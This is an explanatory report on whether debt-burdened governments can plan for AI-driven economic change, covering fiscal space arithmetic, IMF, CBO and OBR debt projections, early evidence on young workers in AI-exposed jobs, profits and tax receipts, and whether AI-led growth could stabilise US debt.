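# Whether governments short of money can plan for economic change caused by AI

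## What fiscal room is and how much governments have

Fiscal room, also called fiscal space, is how much more a government could borrow or spend without putting its debt on an ever-rising path. A government with plenty of it can borrow to meet a recession, a war or a wave of unemployment and spread the cost over many years, but one without it has to raise taxes or cut other spending just when people most need help.

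Artificial intelligence (AI) may make economies richer by doing work that people now do for pay. It may also put some people out of work, hold down the wages of others, and move income from wages to the profits of the firms that own or use it. Governments would then collect less from some taxes and more from others, and they might want to pay for income support, retraining or power lines. Most would start with high debts and rising interest bills, and none knows how large the change will be or when it will come.

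### How debt grows

Economists measure a government's debt as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. This debt ratio depends partly on the primary balance, which is revenue minus spending other than interest on the debt. A primary surplus reduces the debt and a primary deficit adds to it. The ratio also depends on "r minus g", the interest rate on government debt minus the growth rate of GDP, because interest adds to the debt while GDP growth shrinks it relative to the economy.

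The rule that joins them takes two steps to derive. This year's debt equals last year's debt plus interest, less the primary surplus. Divide that by this year's GDP, which is last year's multiplied by (1 + g), then subtract last year's ratio:

change in the debt ratio = (r − g) / (1 + g) × last year's debt ratio − primary balance

The two rates must either both include inflation or both exclude it. Here, r is the average interest rate on all government debt, which can be well below the rate on newly issued bonds. A jump in market rates therefore takes years to affect r fully, as the government replaces maturing bonds with new ones at higher rates.

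Setting the change in the debt ratio to zero gives the debt-stabilising primary balance. For a government with debt of 100% of GDP, an interest rate of 4% and growth of 3.5%, interest and growth together add 0.48 points to the ratio in a year, so a primary surplus of about 0.5% of GDP keeps it steady. If growth rises to 3.9% and nothing else changes, a surplus of about 0.1% is enough, and the government can spend roughly 0.4% of GDP more every year without the ratio rising. If the interest rate also rises by 0.4 points, almost all of that gain disappears.

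| Case | Debt (% of GDP) | r | g | Primary balance that holds debt steady (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 4.0% | 3.5% | surplus of 0.48 |
| Faster growth | 100 | 4.0% | 3.9% | surplus of 0.10 |
| Faster growth, dearer debt | 100 | 4.4% | 3.9% | surplus of 0.48 |
| Starting point, twice the debt | 200 | 4.0% | 3.5% | surplus of 0.97 |
| Growth above the interest rate | 100 | 3.0% | 5.0% | deficit of 1.90 |

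The last row shows a comfortable position that many governments were in for years. When the economy's growth rate is higher than the interest rate, a government can run a primary deficit every year and keep its debt ratio steady. The fourth row shows why high debt is a burden even in calm times, since any given difference between r and g costs twice as much.

The fiscal gap is the actual primary balance minus the balance that would stabilise debt. If the government at the starting point runs a primary deficit of 2% of GDP, its fiscal gap is about −2.5%, and its debt is rising.

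### Where governments stand

In its April 2026 Fiscal Monitor, *Fiscal Policy under Pressure*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that global public debt was just under 94% of GDP in 2025. It projects that debt will reach 100% by 2029, a year sooner than it had expected twelve months earlier. Debt was last that high relative to GDP just after the Second World War. The United States and China account for most of the increase.

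Governments as a whole have much less fiscal room than they had a decade ago. The IMF calculates that the global fiscal gap averaged +1.2% of GDP in 2014–19 and will average +0.1% in 2024–29. Higher spending and weaker revenue explain almost all of the decline. Higher interest rates lowered the gap by another 0.84 points, but higher inflation, which raises the g in the rule, offset 0.79 points of that.

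The IMF expects the global debt ratio to rise by about 8 points between 2025 and 2031, even though a fiscal gap just above zero should keep debt steady. It projects that primary deficits will add an average of 1.9 points a year and interest 3.1, while real growth will subtract 2.4 and inflation 2.6, so these four cancel out. The remaining 1.4 points a year come from "stock-flow adjustments", which are changes in debt that don't pass through the budget deficit, such as money borrowed to lend to a state company or a fall in the currency that makes foreign debts larger. The IMF notes that these adjustments usually add to debt. Because its fiscal gap excludes them, the gap is a good guide to whether budgets are sound but a poor forecast of debt.

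By October the position looked weaker. Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026), in *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, put the global primary deficit for 2026 at about 3.3% of GDP, when 2.6% would hold debt steady, which leaves a fiscal gap of about −0.7%. The April Fiscal Monitor put the primary deficit at 2.2%. Some of the difference may come from how the IMF counted each time, but the position has clearly worsened. Rodrigo Valdes, who heads the IMF's fiscal department, said that results for the year were worse than the fund had expected six months before. According to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026), interest rates on debt now exceed expected growth in a number of countries, which moves those countries from the bottom row of the table towards the top one.

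The average ten-year government bond yield (the annual return lenders demand) in the G7 group of large rich economies rose by more than a percentage point between February and September 2026, to its highest in nearly two decades. Dabla-Norris and Valdes expect governments' average interest cost to keep rising, from 2.3% in 2021 to 3.7% by 2031, because governments refinance old debt at higher rates only as it falls due.

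These are all central projections. The IMF also estimates "debt-at-risk", the level debt could reach if things went badly over the next three years. In April it put this near 117% of global GDP, about 20 points above its median projection. A long war in the Middle East would add 4 points. A collapse in the value of AI companies, in which US shares fell by 20% and the shock spread to lending worldwide, would add 2.4 points. Governments that hope AI will rescue their budgets therefore face a fiscal risk if AI disappoints.

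In its February 2026 baseline, which assumes current law continues, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the forecaster that serves Congress, projected that U.S. federal debt held by the public would rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036, passing the record of 106% from 1946. The primary deficit, which excludes interest, shrinks from 2.6% to 2.1% of GDP over the decade, but rising interest costs push the total deficit from 5.8% to 6.7%. (The IMF's figure for American debt is higher, 123.9% in 2025, because it is a gross figure for every level of government.) The CBO's long-term projection reaches 129% in 2040 and 175% in 2056, according to *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits.

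Even 175% rests on the generous assumption that several tax cuts will expire as the law provides, although Congress often renews such cuts. *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* (Auerbach and Gale, 2026) projects 211% if Congress extends the temporary tax cuts and maintains government services. The baseline also counts revenue from many tariffs that the Supreme Court has since ruled against.

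Interest rates are also already above the CBO's baseline, which assumed an average ten-year yield of 4.1% for 2026. On 24 September the yield was 5.2%. If rates settle one percentage point above the baseline, debt in 2056 comes to 222% of GDP and the economy is 3% smaller, according to CBO estimates in *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026), a press release by the Senate Budget Committee's Democrats. CRFB's *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026) summarises a shorter-term CBO exercise, in which rates stay 0.5 to 1.5 points above the baseline until 2036 and debt that year is 124% to 133% of GDP instead of 120%.

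The CBO's growth forecast already includes faster productivity from the spread of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. A finance minister who added a separate estimate of AI's economic gains to this forecast would count some of them twice.

The UK's independent fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, projected the public finances fifty years ahead in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026). In its baseline, government plans turn a primary deficit of 1.4% of GDP in 2025–26 into a surplus of 1.5% in 2030–31, the largest since 2000–01, and debt stays roughly level. An ageing population then pushes non-interest spending from 40% of GDP to 49% by 2075–76, while revenue stays near 41%. Debt starts to rise in 2032–33 and is on a clearly unsustainable course by the late 2040s.

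To keep debt in the mid-2070s at no more than 95% of GDP, its forecast level for 2030–31, the government would have to improve the primary balance by 3.8% of GDP from 2031–32 and keep it there. That is roughly what the OBR expects day-to-day departmental spending on education to come to in 2030–31. If ministers waited until the early 2050s, the bill would be 8%. (The OBR calls these amounts fiscal gaps as well, but it measures them against a chosen debt level at a chosen date, so nobody should set them beside the IMF's.)

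The OBR does not regard these paths as forecasts, because some government would act long before the end. The baseline also optimistically assumes no recessions and no rise in interest rates as debt grows. British governments have repeatedly postponed consolidations like the one now under way. When the OBR left the primary deficit at 1.4% of GDP, debt began to rise rapidly almost immediately, in the early 2030s. A major shock every nine years, about the recent frequency, added a further 50% of GDP to debt by 2075–76.

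### Why the same debt weighs differently

The debt ratio does not measure fiscal room. Japan's government owed 206.5% of GDP in 2025 and Nigeria's owed 35.5%, yet Japan has some room and Nigeria does not have a great deal. The average debt ratio for low-income countries was 48.2%, less than half the average for rich countries.

Japan has more fiscal room than its debt suggests. The IMF puts its fiscal gap for 2024–29 at +4% of GDP, against about zero a decade earlier, and expects its debt ratio to fall to 192.8% by 2031. Stronger tax revenue contributed 2.6 points to that improvement and inflation 3.4. Much of Japan's debt is long-term, so when prices began to rise, GDP in cash terms rose at once while the average interest rate on the debt hardly moved. This advantage shrinks as old bonds mature. The IMF expects Japan's overall deficit to widen from 1.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.0% in 2031, and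 Japanese bond yields have reached record highs.

Germany's debt is only 62.9% of GDP, but its fiscal gap has gone from +3.6% to −1.5% because it loosened its constitutional limit on borrowing to pay for public investment and other priorities. Its debt ratio will rise to about 74% by 2031 and still be far below that of France, Britain or the United States. Germany has more room than Japan despite its worse fiscal gap, because it is spending room that it had saved up. The fiscal gap shows whether debt is rising or falling, so it has to be considered together with the level of debt and the terms on which lenders will provide more.

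Poor countries have trouble with the terms on which they can borrow. Nigeria's debt ratio is low and the IMF expects it to fall, so by the debt rule it should be able to borrow more. But the rule uses the interest rate on existing debt, and many poor countries owe a good part of theirs to official lenders on easy terms. The next loan would come from private investors and cost much more. A low or falling ratio can even be a sign that lenders have stopped lending to a country.

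A government with a larger debt can spend a smaller share of its revenue on interest. A hypothetical country that owes 200% of GDP at 1% interest and collects 35% of GDP in taxes spends about 6% of its tax revenue on interest. One that owes 40% at 8% and collects 13% spends about a quarter. Low-income countries now spend over 15% of their tax revenue on interest, up from about 9% in 2011–19, according to IMF figures reported by AsiaOne.

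The currency a government borrows in is one of several things that decide which of the two a country resembles. When the exchange rate falls, debt jumps for a government that owes dollars but not for one that borrows in its own currency. Several large emerging economies have moved towards borrowing in their own currencies from their own citizens and banks, but lower-rated countries mostly cannot. According to the IMF, the weaker borrowers among emerging and frontier markets sold about half as many bonds in 2025 as before, at much shorter maturities.

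A government's borrowing costs also depend on who lends to it. For years after 2010, central banks bought much of the new debt of rich countries and cared little about the return. Now they are letting their holdings shrink, and private investors, including hedge funds that trade with borrowed money, set the price. The United States still pays less than it otherwise would because investors value Treasury bonds as a safe asset, but heavy borrowing is eroding that advantage. When extra borrowing raises American yields, foreign yields rise by almost as much, so other governments pay more to borrow too.

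The sooner a government's debt falls due, the sooner higher interest rates raise its borrowing costs. Nearly 30% of the debt of the G7 countries and Spain now falls due within a year. The interest rate in the debt rule, r, usually changes slowly, but it changes quickly for this part of their debt.

Fiscal room also depends on the capacity to tax. Britain's tax take is on course to reach 43% of GDP in 2030–31, up from 37% in 2019–20 and slightly above the average for advanced economies, and the OBR thinks further rises would bring worsening trade-offs. The American federal government collects only 17.5% of GDP, not counting state and city taxes, so it has more capacity in reserve but lacks the agreement to use it. Congress passed large deficit-cutting laws in the 1980s and 1990s but, as Econofact points out, has passed none in the past quarter-century. Poor countries often lack the administration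 to collect more, and the foreign aid that used to cover part of the shortfall is shrinking, in some cases faster than governments can replace it.

Nobody can say exactly how much fiscal room a country has left, partly because it depends on lenders' confidence, which can fall quickly. If investors come to fear that a government will not pay in full, they ask for higher interest rates, which raise the debt and so justify the fear. This happens faster when debt is high because each rise in rates adds more to the government's costs. *IMF Urges Major Economies to Consolidate Budgets, Before Markets Force Them To* (Morningstar, 2026) quotes Valdes as saying, "What we know is that tipping points are unknown." A finance ministry can use the debt rule to work out what it must do to keep debt stable. How far debt can safely rise is a matter of judgement, so a prudent ministry will leave a margin.

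### Who has already claimed the room, and what AI could change

Governments already faced many other demands on their budgets before AI. Ageing is the biggest and most predictable. In the OBR's baseline, health spending rises from 8% of Britain's GDP in 2030–31 to 13% in 2075–76 and state pensions from 5% to around 9%, while a falling number of children saves less than one percentage point on education. Defence comes next. Britain has promised to spend 3.5% of GDP on it by 2035, and several EU countries have used escape clauses in the bloc's deficit rules to rearm, an expense the IMF expects to last. Climate policy also requires extra public investment, in Britain about half a percentage point of GDP a year at first.

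Energy support is the newest demand on government budgets. Since the war in the Middle East drove up the price of oil, governments have spent an average of around 0.5% of GDP on subsidies and tax cuts to protect consumers, Valdes said in Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026). Where governments block price rises entirely, the cost could be 1% to 1.5% of GDP. In the worked example, 0.5% of GDP equals the entire surplus that a country with debt of 100% of GDP needs to keep its debt ratio steady.

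AI could alter this position through growth, the tax base (the income, spending or wealth on which governments charge tax) and spending. Faster growth would help, because a higher g lowers the primary balance that a government needs. But Dabla-Norris and Valdes list expectations of AI-led growth among the forces already pushing up bond yields, so some of the rise in r may come before the rise in g. The tax base could weaken even if growth arrives, because income may shift from wages to profits, which Britain taxes less. The OBR names this shift as a risk. AI might make hospitals and tax offices cheaper to run, but it might also leave more people in need of support and governments with new power stations and networks to finance. Timing matters too, because governments are already paying the higher interest rates of 2026 and will do so whether or not the growth that investors expect arrives.

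## What jobs, profits and tax receipts show so far

A finance ministry checking in December 2026 whether AI had begun to affect its budget would have started with jobs, because a lost job both reduces tax revenue and raises benefit spending. The most detailed evidence, which is American, shows no general loss of jobs, but a gap has opened among young workers, and economists still dispute its cause.

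### Exposure, adoption and displacement

An occupation's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks that AI could do. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses a commonly used index that gives a task full weight if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half weight if the model would need extra software to do so. Proofreaders, programmers and interpreters score near the top, and bus mechanics and power-line installers near the bottom. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*.

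AI use is still uneven across firms and workers. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), but the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily.

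Displacement is the loss of jobs or tasks to machines or software, and neither exposure to AI nor adoption of it proves that displacement has happened. A translator who works twice as fast may lose half the work, or may win customers who couldn't afford translation before. Few datasets record which firms use AI, so most studies compare employment with exposure scores instead. These studies can show that exposed jobs are doing worse than others, but not that AI is the reason.

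### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known figures come from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, compared people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations with people of the same age in the rest. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the other. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed group, so it does not mean that 19% of jobs were lost.

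Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers appear to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and base pay has hardly moved. Young people's employment has fallen most where people use AI to automate tasks, and is flat or rising where people use it to assist their own work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues think this pattern is hard to explain by interest rates or remote work alone, and note that the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked.

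Education is harder to rule out as a rival explanation. In a slightly different comparison, Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew 19% slower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth up to April 2026. Adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity left the gap at 19%, and adjusting for how easily the work can be done from home cut it to 17%. Adjusting for the share of college-educated workers cut it to 10%, and all the adjustments together cut it to 9%.

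Jobs exposed to AI are mostly graduate jobs, so that result can be read in two ways. If graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, 9% is closer to the truth. If AI is the cause, the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also concede that some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap they found is larger than the one in national surveys.

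Meng and Chen checked the pattern against public data, using quarterly government records of employment by industry and state up to the end of 2025. They calculated the change in young workers' employment in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtracted the same figure for workers aged 35 to 44. This "triple difference" was −0.178 in logarithms, or about −16%. Young workers' employment fell by 0.143 in exposed industries and rose by 0.082 elsewhere, a difference of −0.225. Older workers' employment also grew more slowly in exposed industries than elsewhere, by about 0.047, so roughly a fifth of the young workers' shortfall also appears among older workers.

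The household survey behind the official unemployment rate gave a smaller triple difference, −0.127, for the period up to September 2026. The estimate shrank to −0.020, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when Meng and Chen weighted each combination of occupation, state and month equally.

Meng and Chen also applied the same calculation to the aftermath of the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and got −0.168 and −0.193. Employers cut back on newcomers in any slump, so a gap of this size can open without generative AI. This time, however, older workers have kept their jobs, whereas employment in exposed jobs fell for both age groups in the earlier episodes. That makes the business cycle alone a less convincing explanation, but Meng and Chen do not think their data can attribute the decline to AI.

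Studies that observe which firms use AI disagree about its effect on early-career workers. In Meng and Chen's review, one American study finds that firms adopting AI slowed junior hiring, another links the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers, and a Danish study finds no decline for early-career workers tied to adoption. In France, employers hired fewer young people into permanent jobs in occupations exposed to AI but also ended fewer of their contracts.

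Unemployment figures show even less sign of an effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work and any effect should be easiest to see. Graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out graduates who want a job but haven't started searching. Including them made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

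Displacement should also show up in unemployment insurance claims. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI through May 2026. Claims did rise among college-educated workers in those occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. The three-month average of claims from exposed occupations was falling in the September update. Claims are a poor guide to a hiring freeze, however, because graduates who have never had a job are eligible for little or no unemployment insurance.

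An earlier national study, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is still employed, so the change appears in the ADP gap but not in Fairlie and Wu's figures or California's. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that among graduates in the most exposed subjects, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A government would first notice such a change as slightly lower income tax receipts, long before its spending on benefits changed.

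The next year of American data should help to distinguish between the explanations. In September, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reported mounting evidence that the labour market recovery had regained momentum. If weak hiring in general is the main cause of young workers' troubles, the gap should narrow as hiring picks up. A gap that keeps widening through a recovery would be much stronger evidence that AI is the cause than anything available so far.

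Britain has no comparable test under way. According to the October edition of the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), vacancies are still falling and the number of employees on payrolls may be falling too, while higher energy prices and interest rates slow the economy. This slowdown is enough to hide a modest effect from AI.

### Wages and profits

The labour share, the part of national income paid for work, has fallen to a record low in the United States. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and this year is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers receive less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*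 also reports a record low, but its figure is higher because it covers only the business sector and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their labour.

Profits account for much of the difference. An Economist article, republished by Hindustan Times as *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (2026), reports that pre-tax corporate earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that earnings rose 23% in the year to the third quarter, to $4.42 trillion, while the economy grew 6% in cash terms. The two evidently count earnings differently, but both show profits growing several times as fast as GDP.

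It is much harder to say how much of the rise in profits comes from AI, but the timing suggests that most of it does not. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) reports that after-tax profits rose from 5.8% of GDP in 2000 to 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026. They had reached 10.7% by the end of 2024, so about three-quarters of the rise came before AI was common in workplaces. The gains also extend beyond technology. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics and 270% in the information industry, but also by 292% in chemicals, which is largely drugs, and 590% in fossil fuels. Profits in food processing rose by 47.5%, slightly less than GDP.

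The job displacement that economists have measured so far is too small to explain the rise in after-tax profits, which was 1.5% of GDP in less than two years. If young workers in exposed occupations would normally earn 3% of all employee pay, a 19% shortfall in their employment would cut the national wage bill by about 0.6%, or 0.3% of national income, even if none of them found other work.

AI has probably raised profits through investment. Suppose a cloud company buys chips for $10 billion from a manufacturer whose costs were $4 billion. The manufacturer books a $6 billion profit at once. The buyer spreads its cost over five years and records only $2 billion of it in the first, so the two companies' combined profits rise by $4 billion that year. In each of the next four years, their combined profits are $2 billion lower unless the chips bring in enough income to cover that cost. While spending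 on data centres keeps growing, national profits look strong even if no customer has yet used AI to replace any workers. Those profits would fall if spending levelled off and the returns were disappointing.

The recent fall in the labour share has too many causes for a government to treat the 2026 figure as a measure of AI's effect on wages. Simulations of how much tax revenue would be lost if AI moved income away from workers therefore have to assume the size of that shift.

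### Tax receipts

Taxes on pay are still the British government's largest source of revenue. The country's official forecaster expects income tax (excluding the self-assessed part) and National Insurance, a payroll contribution, to bring in two-fifths of all receipts this year.

| UK tax | Receipts, 2026–27 (£ billion) | % of GDP, 2026–27 | % of GDP, 2031–32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax (not self-assessed) and National Insurance | 520 | 16.2 | 16.5 |
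| Value added tax | 186 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Onshore corporation tax | 107 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Self-assessed income tax | 63 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Capital gains tax | 26 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Capital gains tax, which people pay when they sell an asset for more than it cost, raises only 2% of receipts. But the OBR expects receipts from it to grow from £26 billion to £41 billion over five years, largely because it forecasts rising share prices. This growth accounts for about a fifth of the increase in total receipts as a share of GDP. Self-assessed income tax includes tax on dividends, so part of its growth depends on company profits too.

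The OBR also tested how its forecast would change if the economy differed from it by the usual margin of error, which by 2031–32 is about 6% for earnings and 10% for share prices. Earnings 6% lower would reduce income tax and National Insurance receipts by £50 billion a year, and share prices 10% lower would reduce receipts from several taxes by £12 billion. A 1% shortfall in earnings would therefore reduce receipts by about seven times as much as a 1% shortfall in share prices.

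But share prices can fall much further and faster than pay. If London shares followed the 20% drop in US shares in the IMF's April scenario, and the loss grew in proportion, it would cost Britain about £24 billion a year. The government expects to meet its main fiscal rule in 2029–30 with only £15 billion to spare. The March edition of the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) already included share prices among the key risks.

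Recent strength in British tax receipts owes more to inflation, banks and tax policy than to AI. Between March and October the OBR raised its forecast for this year's receipts by £12 billion. Income tax and National Insurance added £8.5 billion, corporation tax £5.8 billion and capital gains tax £4.8 billion. Weaker receipts from property and other taxes offset some of this. Higher inflation raised pay and profits in cash terms, and the financial sector accounted for about three-quarters of the revision to corporation tax. Borrowing still rose by about £18 billion, because inflation and interest rates also increased spending.

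Policy changes make it hard to identify AI's effects by comparing tax receipts over longer periods. The main corporation tax rate rose from 19% to 25% in 2023, and most income tax thresholds are frozen until April 2031, which pushes people into higher bands as their pay rises. Capital gains tax receipts jumped by 78% in 2025–26, partly because investors had hurried to sell before a Budget that they expected to raise the tax rate. In March the OBR estimated that this rush had added a net £3.2 billion of tax to the year of the sales. HM Revenue and Customs later examined when in the year people had sold and put the figure at £1.5 billion, so more of the jump now looks lasting.

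American tax receipts are harder still to interpret. Since Congress changed the law in 2025, a company can deduct the whole cost of new servers from its taxable profit in the year it buys them. Suppose a company earns $10 billion before counting $5 billion of servers. If its accounts spread that cost over five years, it reports a profit of $9 billion but pays the 21% federal tax on only $5 billion, so its bill is $1.05 billion instead of $1.89 billion. In the next four years its taxable profit exceeds its reported profit. A data-centre boom therefore holds down corporation tax for as long as spending keeps rising, and a 30% increase in pre-tax earnings may bring much less than 30% more tax.

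Share prices also affect federal income tax receipts. People pay tax on gains when they sell shares, and employees paid partly in shares owe income tax on them as if they were wages. Tax withheld from pay can therefore rise in a good year for technology shares even if employment is flat. Tariffs make total receipts harder still to interpret, since they raised customs revenue before the Supreme Court ruled against many of them.

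### Forecasts, and why the data cannot yet choose between them

Expert forecasts are more cautious than much public talk about AI. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, proven forecasters and the public about the American economy. The typical respondent in each group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in the usual medium-run official and private forecasts and 1.7% in the long-run ones. The typical respondent also expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall only slightly, by about as much as ageing would cause anyway.

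The researchers then asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists' median forecasts for 2050 were growth of 3.5% a year, a participation rate of 55% and the richest tenth holding 80% of wealth, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). The researchers equate that participation rate with roughly 10 million fewer jobs. This would be awkward for a budget, because the economy would be bigger but fewer people would pay tax on wages.

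The forecasts also vary widely within each scenario. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the median participation forecast for 2050 as 59.2% with slow progress, 57.0% with moderate progress and 55.0% with rapid progress, against 62.6% in 2025. But for rapid progress, a tenth of economists forecast 45.5% or lower, and another tenth forecast 61.0% or higher, which is above the median for slow progress. For 2030, the top of the range for rapid progress is 62.3%, almost the same as the 2025 rate.

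The survey in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* ran from October 2025 to February 2026. AI has advanced quickly since then, and some respondents might answer differently now. In its newer and more modest October forecast, the OBR assumes that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to British productivity growth by the medium term, but warns that the scale and timing are highly uncertain.

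Effects of this size disappear in ordinary economic noise. The OBR's central forecast for British growth in 2027 is 1%, with a one-in-five chance that it exceeds 2¼% and a similar chance that the economy shrinks. That corresponds to a typical forecast error (a standard deviation) of about 1.3 points. If errors are independent from year to year, the time needed to tell two growth rates apart with reasonable confidence is roughly:

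years of data = (2 × 1.3 / difference in growth rates)²

It takes about seven years to detect a one-point difference in growth, such as that between 2.5% and 3.5%, and about 170 years to detect the OBR's 0.2 points. Ministries can detect changes sooner by watching particular industries and occupations, as the studies of young workers do, but they then have to guess how those changes will affect the whole economy.

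The figures also arrive late and change afterwards. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* reports that the first annual revision of US employment in 2024 cut the count by 818,000 jobs. The 2026 revision cut only 79,000, the smallest change since 2021, but it still suggested that private employers had been adding 24,000 jobs a month rather than the 38,000 first reported. British statisticians have recently revised their figures for hours worked, which changes the record of productivity growth since the financial crisis. New kinds of job also don't fit the old classification codes, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* describes in detail.

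Tax data can be slower than data on jobs or profits. British capital gains tax on shares sold in one tax year mostly arrives in the January after that year ends. The Treasury will not receive most of the tax on gains from the autumn of 2026 until January 2028, by which time share prices may have fallen. A government that wanted a law to start support automatically when a statistic crossed a set level would need a statistic that moves sooner than this.

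## Whether faster growth from AI would reduce public debt

AI has had no clear effect on tax receipts so far, so the claim that it will reduce public debt rests on projections. Elon Musk supports the claim, calling AI and robotics "the only thing that can solve for the debt situation". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that "the budget may balance without us doing anything because there's so much growth". Riedl (2026) quotes both men and disagrees with them in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*.

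For faster growth from AI to reduce public debt, AI has to make the economy more productive for many years. Tax revenue has to rise at least as fast as GDP, government spending has to rise more slowly, and interest rates must not rise so far that they cancel the gain. Most of the detailed projections are American.

### How fast the economy would have to grow

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that 3% growth would be enough for the country to grow out of its debt. In October, Phillip Swagel, the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), gave a much higher rough estimate (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). He estimated that with interest rates of 4% to 5%, GDP would have to grow by 7% to 8% a year in cash terms, or 5% to 6% after inflation. In the second quarter of 2026 it grew at a rate of 2.2% after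 inflation.

The debt rule gives much the same answer. Suppose debt is 100% of GDP, the average interest rate is 4.5% and the primary deficit stays at this year's 2.6% of GDP. The debt ratio then holds steady only if:

(g − 0.045) / (1 + g) = 0.026, so g ≈ 7.3%

With inflation at 2%, that is a little over 5% in real terms.

*Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026), from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, estimates that growth of only 3.3% would hold debt steady. This is probably lower than Swagel's figure because the committee lets growth improve the budget as well as raise GDP. If revenue rises with GDP and much spending does not, the primary deficit shrinks every year, whereas Swagel's round numbers seem to keep it constant. Swagel also used an interest rate close to the one on new bonds, while the CBO's budget figures imply that the average rate on existing debt is still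 only about 3.2%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the growth needed at 3.5% to 4%.

Bessent's 3% growth is therefore less far-fetched than it looks beside Swagel's estimate. The committee calculates that each extra 0.1 points of annual growth lowers debt in 2036 by 1.6% of GDP. Raising growth from the 1.8% that the CBO expects to 3% would cut the committee's projection for 2036 by about 19 points, from 122% of GDP to about 103%. Debt would almost stop rising as a share of GDP for a decade, but it would not fall. Cutting the deficit to 3% of GDP by 2036 would take growth of 4.4% a year, and balancing the budget would take 7.2%. If Congress extended its temporary tax cuts and some tariffs lapsed, just holding debt steady would take 3.7%.

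Even 3.3% growth would be unusual, as the American economy has grown by 3% or more in only four of the past 20 years, and never in two years running. Such growth was more common in the past because the workforce was expanding, as more women took jobs and the population was younger. Today nearly all the extra growth would have to come from total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of technical progress. The committee estimates that TFP would have to grow by about 2.5% a year for a decade. TFP growth has averaged 1.0% a year over the past two decades, and averaged 1.9% in its best ten years since the Second World War, 1959 to 1968.

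Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey did not rule out growth that fast if AI advanced rapidly. But they also expected lower employment and more concentrated wealth, whereas the committee's threshold assumes broadly shared growth.

### Whether AI is raising productivity

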